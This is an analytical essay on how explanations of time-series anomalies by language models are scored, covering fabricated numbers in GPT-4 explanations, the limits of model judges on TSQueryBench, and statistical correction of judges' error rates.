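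κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With chance agreement of about 50%, this gives 0.808, which they describe as strong.

Raters should agree fairly easily on whether an explanation misquotes a value. Whether its reasoning is "reasonable" is more a matter of opinion, and that judgement determines which explanations the 44% is calculated from. If a stricter reader had moved 20 of the 85 good explanations into the bad category, 67 of the remaining 132, or 51%, would have had wrong numbers. The category definitions also don't give a margin of error, so an index that was off by one may or may not have counted as wrong.

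A more serious difficulty is that GPT-4 can give a good explanation for a wrong verdict. On YAHOO, only 1.3% of the points that GPT-4 flagged were anomalous, and it found only 5.2% of the anomalous points. A few answers with very long lists of indices can lower such averages, so these scores do not rule out 25 correct answers among the 100. But the category for wrong numbers includes wrong indices. If GPT-4 put the same wrong index in its list and in its explanation, the verdict was also wrong, or at best slightly misplaced. Near misses seem to have been common on YAHOO, where the score rose from 0.02 to 0.09 when Dong and colleagues gave credit for detections within a window of five points.

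Dong and colleagues did not match each explanation's category with whether its verdict was correct, so the 67 cases probably include both correct verdicts with fabricated details and verdicts that described a real event in the wrong place. The count is good evidence that GPT-4 often put wrong numbers into sensible explanations, but it doesn't give the exact rate of fabricated explanations among correct verdicts.

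The segments for ECG, SVDB and IOPS came from only 21 series per dataset, so many resembled one another, and hand-picked segments may not represent ordinary data. SVDB's 25% is based on 12 explanations, and even if those were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57%.

### No repeat on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this count on a model from 2025 or 2026. On March 26, 2026, OpenAI shut down the version of GPT-4 that Dong and colleagues used, according to its *Deprecations* page, so the original test can no longer be rerun through the company's public interface. The 44% figure is for a model from early 2024, which much stronger models have since replaced.

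Several later studies made similar checks. The 2026 claim-by-claim check by Chen and colleagues covers only two specialised models built on small general ones. In *Tiny but Trusted*, six annotators rated explanations of 25 plots on how well they avoided unsupported patterns, values, times and causes, with 5 meaning no unsupported claims. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, averaged 1.91, and a version fine-tuned on anomaly explanations averaged 3.84. These ratings suggest that training can reduce the problem, but they can't be converted into a share of explanations with wrong numbers.

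The fine-tuned model also placed 98.0% of its predicted intervals within the visible range of the plot, but 43.8% of the intervals did not overlap any real anomaly before the scoring extended each one by 100 steps.

*Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026) describes a human evaluation of a system called SAGE, which divides the work among several language-model agents. Ten evaluators scored the accuracy, validity, clarity and usefulness of explanations for 25 series, eight of them from Yahoo. SAGE averaged 4.18 out of 5. The evaluators gave overall impressions and did not count wrong indices or values.

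Language models have continued to struggle with locating anomalies in later work. *Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection* names accurate localisation as one of two core challenges and proposes prompts that make the indices explicit. In *ARFBench*, Xie, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on 750 multiple-choice questions about anomalies in real software incidents. GPT-5 answered 62.7% correctly. The questions cover the start, end and size of anomalies, but the score, like F1, does not assess the reasons behind the answers.

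## Explanation scores that do not check the numbers

Dong and colleagues sorted GPT-4's explanations by hand, which is slow. In other studies, people or a model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) score each explanation. Scores are quick to collect and make systems easy to compare, but a scorer can detect an invented number only by comparing it with the true one.

A simple way to test a score is to change a number in the explanation. In the example of the ten sensor readings, "35 lies between 20 and 21" is true and "35 lies between 18 and 24" is false. If the scorer has no information that distinguishes the two versions, they should get the same score.

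### Matching the anomaly type

In the MIT and EPFL master's thesis *Large Language Models for Time Series Anomaly Detection and Explanation*, Cherkaoui (2025) set no limit on how much a model could write before its final answer, hoping this would help it reason. The resulting text included some invented procedures. One explanation of a level shift began "Based on ARIMA decomposition" and cited an increase at index 85 that did not match the expected seasonal component. ARIMA models forecast a series and do not normally split it into components. An explanation of a gradual drift cited exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values the most weight. For an outlier, a model wrote: "Using z-score detection, the spike at t=120 exceeds 3 standard deviations."

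The prompts supplied none of these methods, only the series, sometimes a stretch of normal data, and an instruction to find anomalous values and explain them briefly. The models may have picked up such phrases from writing about time series, where they are common. Cherkaoui gives the three snippets as examples of hallucination but does not count how many explanations had the problem, so the examples do not show how often it occurred.

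Cherkaoui used a model judge to score explanations in bulk. The judge received each explanation with the true type of the anomaly, such as "outlier" or "level shift", and returned 1 if they matched and 0 if not. The alignment score is the share of explanations that got a 1.

The invented z-score sentence would almost certainly pass as a description of an outlier, because it describes a spike far from the mean. Changing t=120 to t=320, or 3 standard deviations to 6, would give the judge no reason to change its answer. Both z-scores are also arithmetically possible, since each series in the scoring experiment had 500 values, which allows z-scores up to 499/√500, or about 22. Checking whether there was a spike at t=120, and how large it was, would require the series itself.

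Cherkaoui inserted seven types of anomaly into NASA spacecraft data. In one set-up, the prompt listed the anomalous values and asked only for an explanation, and the alignment score was 0.302. In eight others, the model also had to find the anomaly, and the scores ranged from 0.090 to 0.170. Naming one of the seven types at random would score about 0.14. The scores in those eight set-ups were lower partly because the model missed some anomalies and so could not name their type.

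The following table gives the scores by type. The last two columns come from a set-up that used one prompt for both finding and explaining the anomaly.

| Anomaly type | Alignment, anomalous values supplied | Alignment, model had to find them | F1 for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden spike | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Sudden drop | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradual drift | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Outlier | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
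| Level shift | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Change in variance | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixture of types | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.44 |

For level shifts, the alignment score adds information that F1 lacks. The model detected level shifts better than any other anomaly type, but none of its explanations matched the type. An operator who relied on those explanations would have looked for the wrong kind of fault.

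The 0.84 for outliers is harder to interpret, because a model that called every anomaly an outlier would score 1 in that row without reading the data, and about 0.14 overall. The relatively high scores for outliers, spikes and mixtures could come from a model that usually describes a sudden jump, whatever the data contain. Ruling this out would require knowing how often the model described the other types as outliers, which the scores do not show.

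The outlier label also does not fit its definition. Cherkaoui defines an outlier as a deviation that does not span several consecutive steps, yet the outliers in the dataset last 12.8 steps on average. A careful explanation that reported thirteen unusual readings in a row might therefore fail to match the label. Cherkaoui acknowledges that the score may not capture insights that go beyond the label. A good explanation can therefore score poorly, just as an invented one can score well.

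These results come from small models. Cherkaoui tried four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and chose Mistral 7B for the main experiments because it followed instructions best. IBM's Granite responded to the same task with a solution to a Python programming puzzle.

Larger models can name anomaly types much more reliably. In their LLMAD paper, which appeared at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of eight types and tested it on 100 anomalies. People had labelled each anomaly with one or more types, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any of them. GPT-4 was correct in 90% of cases on a dataset of web service measurements, 79% on a dataset of business and server indicators, and 93% on Yahoo's data. GPT-3.5 was correct in between 14% and 38% of cases.

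Even 93% would not rule out frequent errors in the numbers, because a model can correctly call something a spike while misquoting the neighbouring values. Dong and colleagues found a wrong index or value in 49% of the acceptable explanations that a slightly later version of GPT-4 wrote for Yahoo data. Their prompts differed from LLMAD's, however, and LLMAD lists an index beside each value, which may have reduced such errors.

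### Ratings by engineers

People can look at the data, so their ratings could in principle catch invented numbers. Five engineers, with an average of three years' experience in anomaly detection, rated explanations from LLMAD's detailed prompt against explanations from a standard prompt to think step by step. Liu and colleagues selected 100 anomalies, though the published percentages correspond to 97.

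| Rating | LLMAD prompt | Standard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness, out of 5 | 4.06 | 3.58 |
| Usefulness ratings of 4 or 5 | 72% | 56% |
| Average readability, out of 3 | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| Readability ratings of 2 or 3 | 97% | 95% |

Readability covers only the wording, so a sentence with an invented neighbour can get full marks.

Accuracy counts towards usefulness. Under the rubric, explanations get the lowest grade if they "don't match data", are illogical or come with the wrong alarm level. An explanation that only restates the rules gets a 2, and one that gives partial support gets a 3. Grades 4 and 5 require the model to find all the anomalies and set the right alarm level. For a 5, the explanation must also help locate the root cause.

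One score therefore covers the match with the data, the verdict, the alarm level and the amount of detail. Suppose an explanation finds every anomaly and sets the right alarm level but misquotes one neighbouring value. The mismatch with the data would make it a 1, but it otherwise fits the description of a 4 or 5. The rubric has no rule for this case. Liu and colleagues also do not mention asking the engineers to look up the quoted values.

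An average rating of 4.06 means that at most 23.5% of the ratings were 1s, the lowest grade. The share would be that high only if all the other ratings were 5s, in which case a share p of 1s gives an average of 5 − 4p. So if the engineers had checked every number and given a 1 for every mismatch, at most 23.5% of their ratings would have been for explanations with wrong numbers. Without evidence that they did this, we can infer little from the average about how often the numbers were wrong.

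LLMAD's sample explanation describes a spike of 706 between 462 and 329, a claim that has to be checked against the data. A reader can see that the claim is coherent, since 706 is well above both neighbours, but it would be equally coherent if the neighbours were 520 and 410. A full check of the explanation would cover five positions, five values and ten neighbours.

Even an engineer with a chart of the original data could not simply read off these numbers, because LLMAD rescales the data before the model sees it. It converts each value x to

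x′ = 1000(x − b)/a,

rounded to a whole number, where a and b depend on the data. Suppose that a is 500 and b is 100. The original values behind 706, 462 and 329 would then be about 453, 331 and 265. The engineer would see a spike to 453 where the explanation says 706, and might conclude that the model had made the number up. An engineer who was less concerned with the exact figures might see a spike in the right place and accept the explanation without checking the neighbours.

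Rescaling also changes percentages. In this example, the spike is 53% above the previous value in the model's rescaled data but 37% above it in the original. Z-scores stay the same apart from rounding, because shifting and stretching all the values does not change how many standard deviations apart they are. A checker therefore needs to know which version of the data each figure refers to.

Length may also have affected the ratings. Answers to the LLMAD prompt averaged 281 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 189 for the standard prompt. The extra detail probably raised the usefulness ratings, since the top grade requires a comprehensive explanation. Unless raters check for accuracy, usefulness ratings can favour detailed text even when the details are false, whereas a count of faulty explanations favours vague text.

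Lan and colleagues gave the raters of their AXIS system a plot of the whole series with the relevant stretch highlighted. Two experts independently assessed the answers to each of 140 questions and ranked AXIS first on average for all three question formats. With a plot, a rater can easily reject a claimed spike where the line is flat or a claimed fall where it rises. It is much harder to tell from a plot whether a value is 2.05 or 2.26. The questionnaire also included the expected answer, so a rater could compare the system's answer with that and pay little attention to the plot.

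### Comparison with a reference explanation

A model's explanation can also be compared with one that someone else has written, which is a more detailed standard than a type label. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for anomalies in smart homes, such as an air conditioner and a heater running in the same living room. The models had to identify whether something was wrong from device states and sensor readings, and explain why.

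The judge, GPT-5-mini, compared each model's reason with a human-written one and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. To get a 4, a reason had to include the same main cause as the human's and at least one key piece of evidence. Zou and colleagues counted reasons rated 4 or 5 as valid. They tested models from 2025 on 100 anomalies that were visible in a single snapshot of the home and 100 that required a sequence of events. Gemini 3 Pro gave valid reasons for 74% of the snapshot anomalies and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 72%, while most models were below 70%. On the sequences, the best model's average rating was 3.19.

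The explanation score depends partly on the model's verdict. The judge's rubric gives an empty reason a 1. In the full benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro missed about 15% of the snapshot anomalies. If these misses counted as empty reasons, they could account for more than half of the 26% of cases in which Gemini's reason was not valid.

Comparing a model's explanation with a human-written reference can reveal mistakes that checking the type label would not. For example, an explanation that attributed the living room problem to the open curtain would get a low rating, because the reference attributes it to the conflict between the air conditioner and the heater. The judge can also detect when an explanation contradicts the reference.

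But the judge is given only the two texts. The living-room snapshot gives the indoor humidity as 46, which is not in the reference. If a model correctly identified the conflict but added that the humidity was 80, the judge could not detect the error. The judge's instructions are also to ignore timestamps and weather unless they are central to the cause. That makes sense for the living room, but in a second example someone left a kitchen tap running for hours. The times are the main evidence there, and the judge has to determine that on its own.

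Zou and colleagues also check part of the model's evidence against the record. They compare the devices the model names as responsible with those that were, dividing the number of devices on both lists by the number on at least one. If the air conditioner and heater are responsible and the model names both plus the curtain, it scores 2/3. Gemini 3 Pro again had the best average for snapshots, at 0.491. The score falls when a model names a device that was not responsible, but not when it invents a reading from one that was.

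Lan and colleagues used a judge in much the same way to evaluate AXIS on time series. They gave Gemini 2.5 the expected answer, the system's answer and the question about a stretch of data, but not the data itself. They told it to ignore mismatched indices and "just focus on the content".

In one case, AXIS correctly answered that a stretch was stable but gave three values for two steps when it mentioned a brief increase "at steps 6 and 7 (2.27, 1.73, 2.38)". The answer still scored 5.00, the maximum, and Lan and colleagues call the passage a precise characterisation. A competing system placed 2.27 at step 6 and 2.37 at step 8, which suggests that the three values belong to steps 6, 7 and 8. Its answer scored 4.30, perhaps because it also mentioned isolated anomalies. The error in the AXIS answer is minor, but the score would mislead anyone who used it to check whether the system tracked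 positions correctly.

The reference answer can also be wrong. A language model wrote the expected answers for AXIS's benchmark. It was instructed not to quote exact values but sometimes did. One expected answer describes "five elevated values (2.26, 2.05, 2.05, 2.05, 0.71)" above a baseline of around 0.7, but the fifth value is not elevated. A system that correctly reported four elevated values would disagree with this reference.

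The weighting can hide inaccuracies even when the judge notices them. For open-ended questions, accuracy and completeness each make up 35% of the total and relevance makes up 30%. An answer could get 5 for relevance, 5 for completeness and only 2 for accuracy, the grade for "several factual errors affecting reliability". Its total would be

0.30 × 5 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 2 = 3.95.

AXIS, the best system in the comparison, averaged 3.02. For true-or-false questions, a wrong verdict limits the correctness grade to 2 out of 5, however good the explanation is, so this score partly reflects whether the verdict was right.

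### The case for explaining shapes

The series 10, 20, 10, 20, 10, 10, 10, 20 shows why Lan and colleagues prefer shapes to lists of values. An explanation could accurately say that the sixth value and both its neighbours are 10, but this would be useless because 10 is an ordinary value in this series. The sixth value is anomalous because the cycle misses a peak there.

The AXIS paper gives two reasons why language models often fail to produce this kind of explanation. Some systems show the model only a short stretch of data, which may include a V-shaped dip but not enough context to determine whether the dip is a fault or part of a regular cycle. Other systems give the model summary statistics, which it tends to repeat. An explanation that a series is anomalous because its "variance increased" may be true, but it gives an engineer little information about what happened. AXIS therefore combines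 the values in the stretch with information about the whole series from a separate model trained on time series.

A score that only counted correct numbers would miss the value of explanations that describe shapes. But AXIS seems to need the numbers even when its answers describe shapes. When Lan and colleagues removed the values in the stretch from its input, its accuracy grade on open-ended questions fell from 2.87 to 2.00. This evidence is indirect, because the grades come from the judge that did not see the data.

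Claims about shapes can also be false. A checker can test "the cycle misses a peak" just as it can test a quoted value, but it has to work out the length of the cycle first. Adding a number or two makes the check easier without turning the explanation into a list. For example, a model could write that the cycle misses a peak at position 6, where the value is 10 instead of the usual 20.

### What a good score is evidence of

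The four designs differ in which errors they can catch.

| Study | What the scorer compares | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cherkaoui | The explanation and the true anomaly type | The wrong type of anomaly | Wrong positions, values and z-scores; tests that nobody ran |
| Liu and colleagues | The explanation and the engineers' own assessment of the anomaly | Missed anomalies, wrong alarm levels, poor logic, and mismatches that an engineer notices | Wrong values that nobody looks up; tests that nobody ran |
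| Zou and colleagues | The model's reason and a human-written one | The wrong cause or device; contradictions of the reference | Invented readings that the reference does not mention |
| Lan and colleagues, model judge | The answer and a model-written expected answer | Wrong verdicts, wrong shapes and omissions | Misplaced indices, invented values, and errors that the expected answer shares |

A better judge would not solve the problem in designs that withhold the data. Suppose two series have the same type of anomaly and the same reference explanation but different values. The explanation "minute 5 is 85, between 20 and 21" may be true of only one of them, but a judge that sees neither series receives the same inputs for both and has no basis for scoring them differently. It could still catch an explanation that contradicts itself, such as one that gives three values for two steps. To catch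 most other numerical errors, it would need the data, as in *TSQueryBench*.

A high score is weak evidence that a model read the data if a model that had not read it would score almost as well. As a hypothetical example, suppose that among explanations with correct verdicts, half are based on a careful reading and half have invented details. If 95% of the careful explanations and 90% of the invented ones get a high score, a high score raises the probability of a careful reading from 50% to only 95/(95 + 90), or 51%. If a check of every number passes 90% of the careful explanations and 5% of the invented ones, passing that check raises the probability to 90/(90 + 5), or 95%. The example illustrates why a score that depends mostly on the verdict, the anomaly type or the fluency of the text adds little independent evidence.

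Low scores can be more informative than high ones. A model that has read the data carefully should usually tell a drift from a spike, especially when the prompt lists the anomalous values. Cherkaoui's 0.302 for Mistral 7B is therefore evidence that the model understood the data poorly, even allowing for the loose labels. A score of 0.9 would have shown that the model could name the anomaly types, but not that its numbers were right.

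The main reply is that operators need help with a fault, and many of them don't care whether the model read every value. An engineer who knows that an anomaly is an urgent, lasting level shift can send the right person to deal with it, even if the explanation misquotes a neighbouring value. The engineers who rated LLMAD were its potential users, so their ratings are direct evidence that they found the explanations useful. Many operators will also have a chart beside the text that shows the size of a spike. For these purposes, usefulness and the correct anomaly type are worth measuring in their own right.

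The reply is weaker when someone acts on the numbers. In the server example, where response times are normally about 20 milliseconds, a model could correctly flag the spike to 85 but say that normal times lie between 48 and 52. An engineer might rate this explanation as useful and then set a new alarm at 60 milliseconds. The server could then take more than twice its usual time to respond without triggering the alarm.

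## TSQueryBench: can a model judge catch wrong numbers?

A judge that receives the data can at least compare a quoted value with the true one. Sivalingam and colleagues used TSQueryBench, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to test how well language models do this. It contains 500 artificial time series and ten types of question, on topics such as spikes, seasonal drops, shifts in the mean and changes in variability.

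Each series comes with three ready-made explanations. The correct one describes the right event with the right numbers. The partly correct one describes the same event but with numbers altered by up to 15%. The incorrect one gets the event wrong or states that none occurred. Six language models were tested on writing explanations and judging them.

### The spike at step 35

One series of 100 values rises slowly, jumps from 16.17 at step 34 to 89.20 at step 35, and then returns to its trend. The question is whether there is an anomaly, when it happens and how large the change is.

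The correct explanation gives step 35, a rise of 451.51% and a z-score of 4.02. The partly correct one also gives step 35, but with a rise of 470.4% and a z-score of 3.45. The incorrect one states that no anomaly is statistically significant and puts the largest deviation around step 40, with a rise of about 350%.

The partly correct version gives the right verdict with wrong numbers, but it is a mild case because an operator who relied on those numbers would still reach the right conclusion. To reject the percentage, a judge has to look up two values and do one division. A rise of 470.4% from 16.17 would end at about 92, not 89.20. The z-score is harder to check because it depends on the other values in the series. The correct and altered z-scores are both below 9.9, the limit for 100 values, and both exceed the common threshold of 3.

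For this series, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, wrote an explanation that gave the right position, both values and a rise of 451.6%, which differs from the official figure only because of rounding. As a judge, it then graded all three ready-made explanations correctly.

### Writing explanations

Across all question types, between 13% and 38% of each model's explanations were fully correct, and between 22% and 34% were partly correct. Partly correct is the category closest to a right verdict with wrong numbers. These ranges imply that, for every model, partly correct explanations made up between 37% and 72% of those that were at least partly correct. The 44% that Dong and colleagues found for GPT-4 falls inside that range, although their categories and data were different.

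The averages combine question types with very different results. The models explained plain spikes correctly up to 98% of the time, but changes in variability only 0% to 4% of the time. Explaining a spike requires comparing two neighbouring values, while explaining a change in variability requires finding where it begins and then calculating the standard deviation of dozens of values on each side.

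In one such series, the standard deviation falls from about 7.17 to 3.25 around step 45. Qwen3 8B correctly wrote that the swings became smaller, but it placed the change at step 34 and gave only a few high and low values instead of standard deviations. The answer counted as incorrect, the lowest category, so the share of partly correct answers may understate how often right verdicts come with wrong details.

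One annotator graded the models' explanations, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have agreed. This matters most at the boundary between partly correct and incorrect, where the grader must decide how wrong a position can be and still count as partly correct.

### Judging explanations

In one judging test, the models chose the best of the three explanations of a series, and their accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.84. In the other, they graded one explanation at a time as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and their accuracy ranged from 0.29 to 0.72. Guessing would give about 0.33 in either test.

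Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge explanations substantially more reliably than they write them. That conclusion fits Qwen3 8B well, but not the other two models in the breakdown by question type. The figures below are averages over seven of the ten types.

| Judge | Choosing the best of three | Grading one alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.46 | 0.39 |
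| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.75 |

When grading one explanation at a time, Llama and Gemma scored close to chance, but Gemma was right 3% of the time on seasonal drops. Accuracy this far below chance suggests a consistent mistake, such as giving correct explanations one wrong grade and incorrect ones another.

Directly comparing the percentages for writing and judging is also misleading, because a model that wrote explanations at random would almost never produce a correct one, while a random judge would be right a third of the time. The formula for Cohen's kappa can adjust for this, using one third as the chance agreement. The best accuracy for choosing then falls from 0.84 to 0.76, and the worst from 0.41 to 0.12. For grading one explanation alone, the adjusted scores range from 0.58 down to slightly below zero.

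There is still good reason to expect judging to be easier, because a judge can check a proposed change at step 45 without searching for it. Qwen3 8B chose the correct explanation for 62% of the changes in variability, which no model could describe reliably. However, a judge that ruled out only the incorrect explanation and guessed between the other two would be right half the time. With about 50 series per question type, the margin of error on 62% is about 13 percentage points, so the result does not clearly show that Qwen could tell the true standard deviations from the altered ones.

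### How many wrong numbers did the best judge catch?

The best judge could have reached its accuracy of 0.72 while noticing very few of the altered numbers. Suppose a judge never checks numbers, and grades an explanation as incorrect if it gets the event wrong and as correct otherwise. It would misgrade every partly correct explanation and no others, so its accuracy would be 0.67.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the accuracy for partly correct explanations at any overall accuracy a. Each series has one explanation of each grade, so a is the average of the accuracies for the three grades. Neither of the other two can exceed 1, so the accuracy for partly correct explanations is at least 3a − 2. For Qwen3 8B, this gives the following limits.

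| Question type | Accuracy when grading one explanation alone | Minimum share of partly correct explanations graded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.96 | 88% |
| Shift in the mean | 0.91 | 73% |
| Seasonal drop | 0.82 | 46% |
| Structural break | 0.75 | 25% |
| Change in variability | 0.72 | 16% |
| Multi-metric consistency | 0.65 | 0% |
| Relative extremum | 0.45 | 0% |

Qwen must have noticed most of the altered numbers for spikes and shifts in the mean, which is good evidence that a small model can check simple arithmetic against a series. For the last few rows, the accuracy is little or no evidence of this ability. A table of the grades the judge gave to each kind of explanation would show the true shares, which may be much higher than the minimums.

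### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planting errors gives an exact answer key, but the planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes by itself. In one series with a structural break, the mean rises from 9.97 to 20.0, an increase of 100.62%. In the partly correct explanation, the mean rises from 8.66 to 21.37, an increase of "roughly 109.69%", but the increase between those two numbers is 147%. A judge could reject this explanation by checking the arithmetic, without looking at the series.

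A model that invents a neighbouring value may instead calculate its percentage from the invented value. In the example with the ten sensor readings, it could write that 35 is 94% above the previous reading of 18. The arithmetic is correct, so the error can be found only by checking the data, where the previous reading is 20. A judge that only looks for contradictions within the text would catch some of TSQueryBench's alterations but miss this error.

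Other alterations are too small. If alterations are spread evenly between −15% and +15%, about one in fifteen changes a number by less than 1%. An increase of 451.5% might become 448%, which many readers would accept as rounding, but a judge that accepted it would lose a point. This should affect few explanations with several altered numbers, because every change would have to be that small. With two independent alterations, that happens in about one in 225 explanations.

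Medical research also suggests caution about planted errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that judges may miss errors typical of their own model family and sometimes invent flaws. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) compares errors that GPT-4.1 inserted into radiology reports with errors that experts marked. Judges found most of the inserted false findings but undercounted missing findings when there were several. On the expert-marked reports, most judges, including GPT-5, counted too many errors when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more, so a judge's average count could look about right even though it was wrong for most individual reports.

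A strong model is also not necessarily a good judge of unfamiliar mistakes. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), models marked real students' mathematics solutions, and every model's mark differed from the expert's by two points or more in at least 26% of cases.

Planted errors may be more useful for ranking judges than for measuring their accuracy. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of error in answers to exam-style questions, then repeated the test with errors from a second model. The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the errors, but their ranking stayed similar for factual errors, reversed logic and overclaiming. If that also holds for time series, TSQueryBench could help someone choose between Qwen and Gemma, even though it wouldn't show how many real errors either would catch.

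Its artificial series are another limitation. They have clean trends, a known anomaly and a definite answer, whereas a server log may contain several overlapping events with no agreed starting points. The series are also short, at 100 to 500 values, and even within that range Qwen's accuracy at grading explanations fell from 0.78 for the shortest to 0.71 for the longest.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which performed near chance, both date from 2024, and the larger, newer judges available in late 2026 probably do much better. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check the claims of two specialised models, and it agreed with a human annotator on 95.8% of the sampled claims. The errors in these claims were the models' own rather than planted. If about half the sampled claims were unsupported, as in the full set, the judge caught at least 92% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected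 at most 8% of the supported ones.

A small model that only checks whether a statement follows from a source text can also serve as a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), such a model found 92.7% of errors, compared with 91.5% for a large language model with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. Extra material could make a judge worse. In a test on news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. This is a reason to test whether a reference explanation helps a time-series judge that already has the data.

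### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Even a good judge gives a distorted picture of how often explanations are bad. Let h be the true share of bad explanations, s the share of bad explanations that the judge catches, and f the share of good explanations that it wrongly flags. The share that the judge reports as bad, r, has two parts:

r = hs + (1 − h)f.

Rearranging gives r − f = h(s − f), so the true share is

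h = (r − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models.

Suppose that 44 of 100 explanations are bad and that a judge has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It catches about 26 of the 44 bad explanations and wrongly flags about 6 of the 56 good ones. In total it flags 32% of the explanations, although 44% are bad. Of the 68 that it passes, about 18 are bad, so an operator who trusted them all would be wrong about one time in four.

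The same judge can also make a system look worse than it is. A system with 5% bad explanations would get a reported rate of 12.5%, because most of the flags would be false alarms. The reported rate is correct only when h = f/(1 − s + f), which is 20% here. It is too high below that point and too low above it, so an imperfect judge makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

It can even rank the systems in the wrong order. Suppose a second system has 36% bad explanations, but its errors are more obvious and the judge catches 80% of them. Its reported rate is 0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.1, or about 35%. This is higher than the first system's 32%, although the second system has fewer bad explanations. A system could therefore improve its score by making errors that are harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one correction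 for several models assumes the judge makes errors at the same rates on each.

To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample of explanations that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues include the uncertainty from this sample in the final margin of error. In the illustration, suppose that the judge grades 1,000 explanations and that people have separately labelled 100 bad ones and 100 good ones. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

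[r(1 − r)/1000 + h²s(1 − s)/100 + (1 − h)²f(1 − f)/100]/(s − f)².

This gives a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 56%. Ignoring the judge's errors would give 32% with a margin of 3 points, a much narrower interval that excludes the true value. Most of the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample, so having people label a few hundred more explanations would reduce it more than having the judge grade another 10,000.

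The correction is unreliable when the judge is barely better than guessing. If the catch rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 30%, the denominator is only 0.05, so a reported rate of 32% corrects to 40%, and a reported rate of 33% corrects to 60%. If the two rates are equal, the denominator is zero, and the judge's reports contain no information about h.

The correction doesn't help when the reported rate is zero, because scaling up zero still gives zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge of AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the fault patterns that people had found, and it reported no faults in one batch. A judge with a 20% chance of catching each bad explanation would miss all of ten bad explanations about 11% of the time. Finding no faults in a small batch is therefore weak evidence unless people have also checked some of the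 explanations.

Researchers already use the correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Their labelled sample contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so they had to assume that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate on those, an assumption they call plausible but untested.

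Applying TSQueryBench's results to real explanations would require a much larger assumption, because the benchmark's errors are planted and its accuracies do not give separate values for s and f. Correcting a reported rate for a particular anomaly detector requires labelled explanations from that detector, including some vague ones and some with small numerical errors.

### When the judge's own reasons are unreliable

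Model judges usually explain their grades, and like the explanations they grade, theirs can be fabricated even when the verdict is correct. A judge may correctly reject "35 lies between 18 and 24" while wrongly claiming that the true neighbours are 19 and 22. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a 2025 critique of model judges, found that the studies it discussed on judges' explanations had not tested whether those explanations were faithful. Some had measured only the explanations' coherence or consistency.

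Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 check the judges' reasons, but only in cases where the verdict was right. A reason passed if it identified the relevant error or basis for comparison, and failed if it merely restated the verdict. On 245 difficult items, 83.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasons passed, compared with 44.4% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Two judges can therefore differ widely in how well they explain correct verdicts. The failure rates are not rates of fabrication, because the failures include vague reasons as well as false ones.

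*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests whether irrelevant information affects judges' verdicts and reasons. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare pairs of deliberately similar summaries of the same document. Two people each checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. Without changing the summaries, the researchers then added labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to older software, and in some runs they swapped the labels.

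The table shows how often each judge preferred the first summary when it had to give a verdict followed by a brief reason.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Adding labels changed the judges' verdicts, but when Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, the judges still preferred the first summary. If they had simply favoured whichever summary carried the language-model label, their preference should have moved to the second. The researchers randomised the order of the summaries, which should rule out a simple preference for the one shown first, so the cause is unclear. The experiment is good evidence that something other than the content affected these judges, but weaker evidence that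 they were following the labels.

The evidence about their reasons is weaker still, because it comes from an automatic measure of text similarity, which Tapwal and colleagues do not treat as a direct test of faithfulness. When the verdict stayed the same, the wording of the explanation often changed, and around 43% of Mistral's explanations were closer in wording to the description the label favoured.

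They also tried a remedy in which the judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations as evidence. It can't edit the notes afterwards, and it has to base its scores and verdict on them. In one test, the judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict and then learned the true labels. They changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt, compared with 5% to 22% with the evidence-first method.

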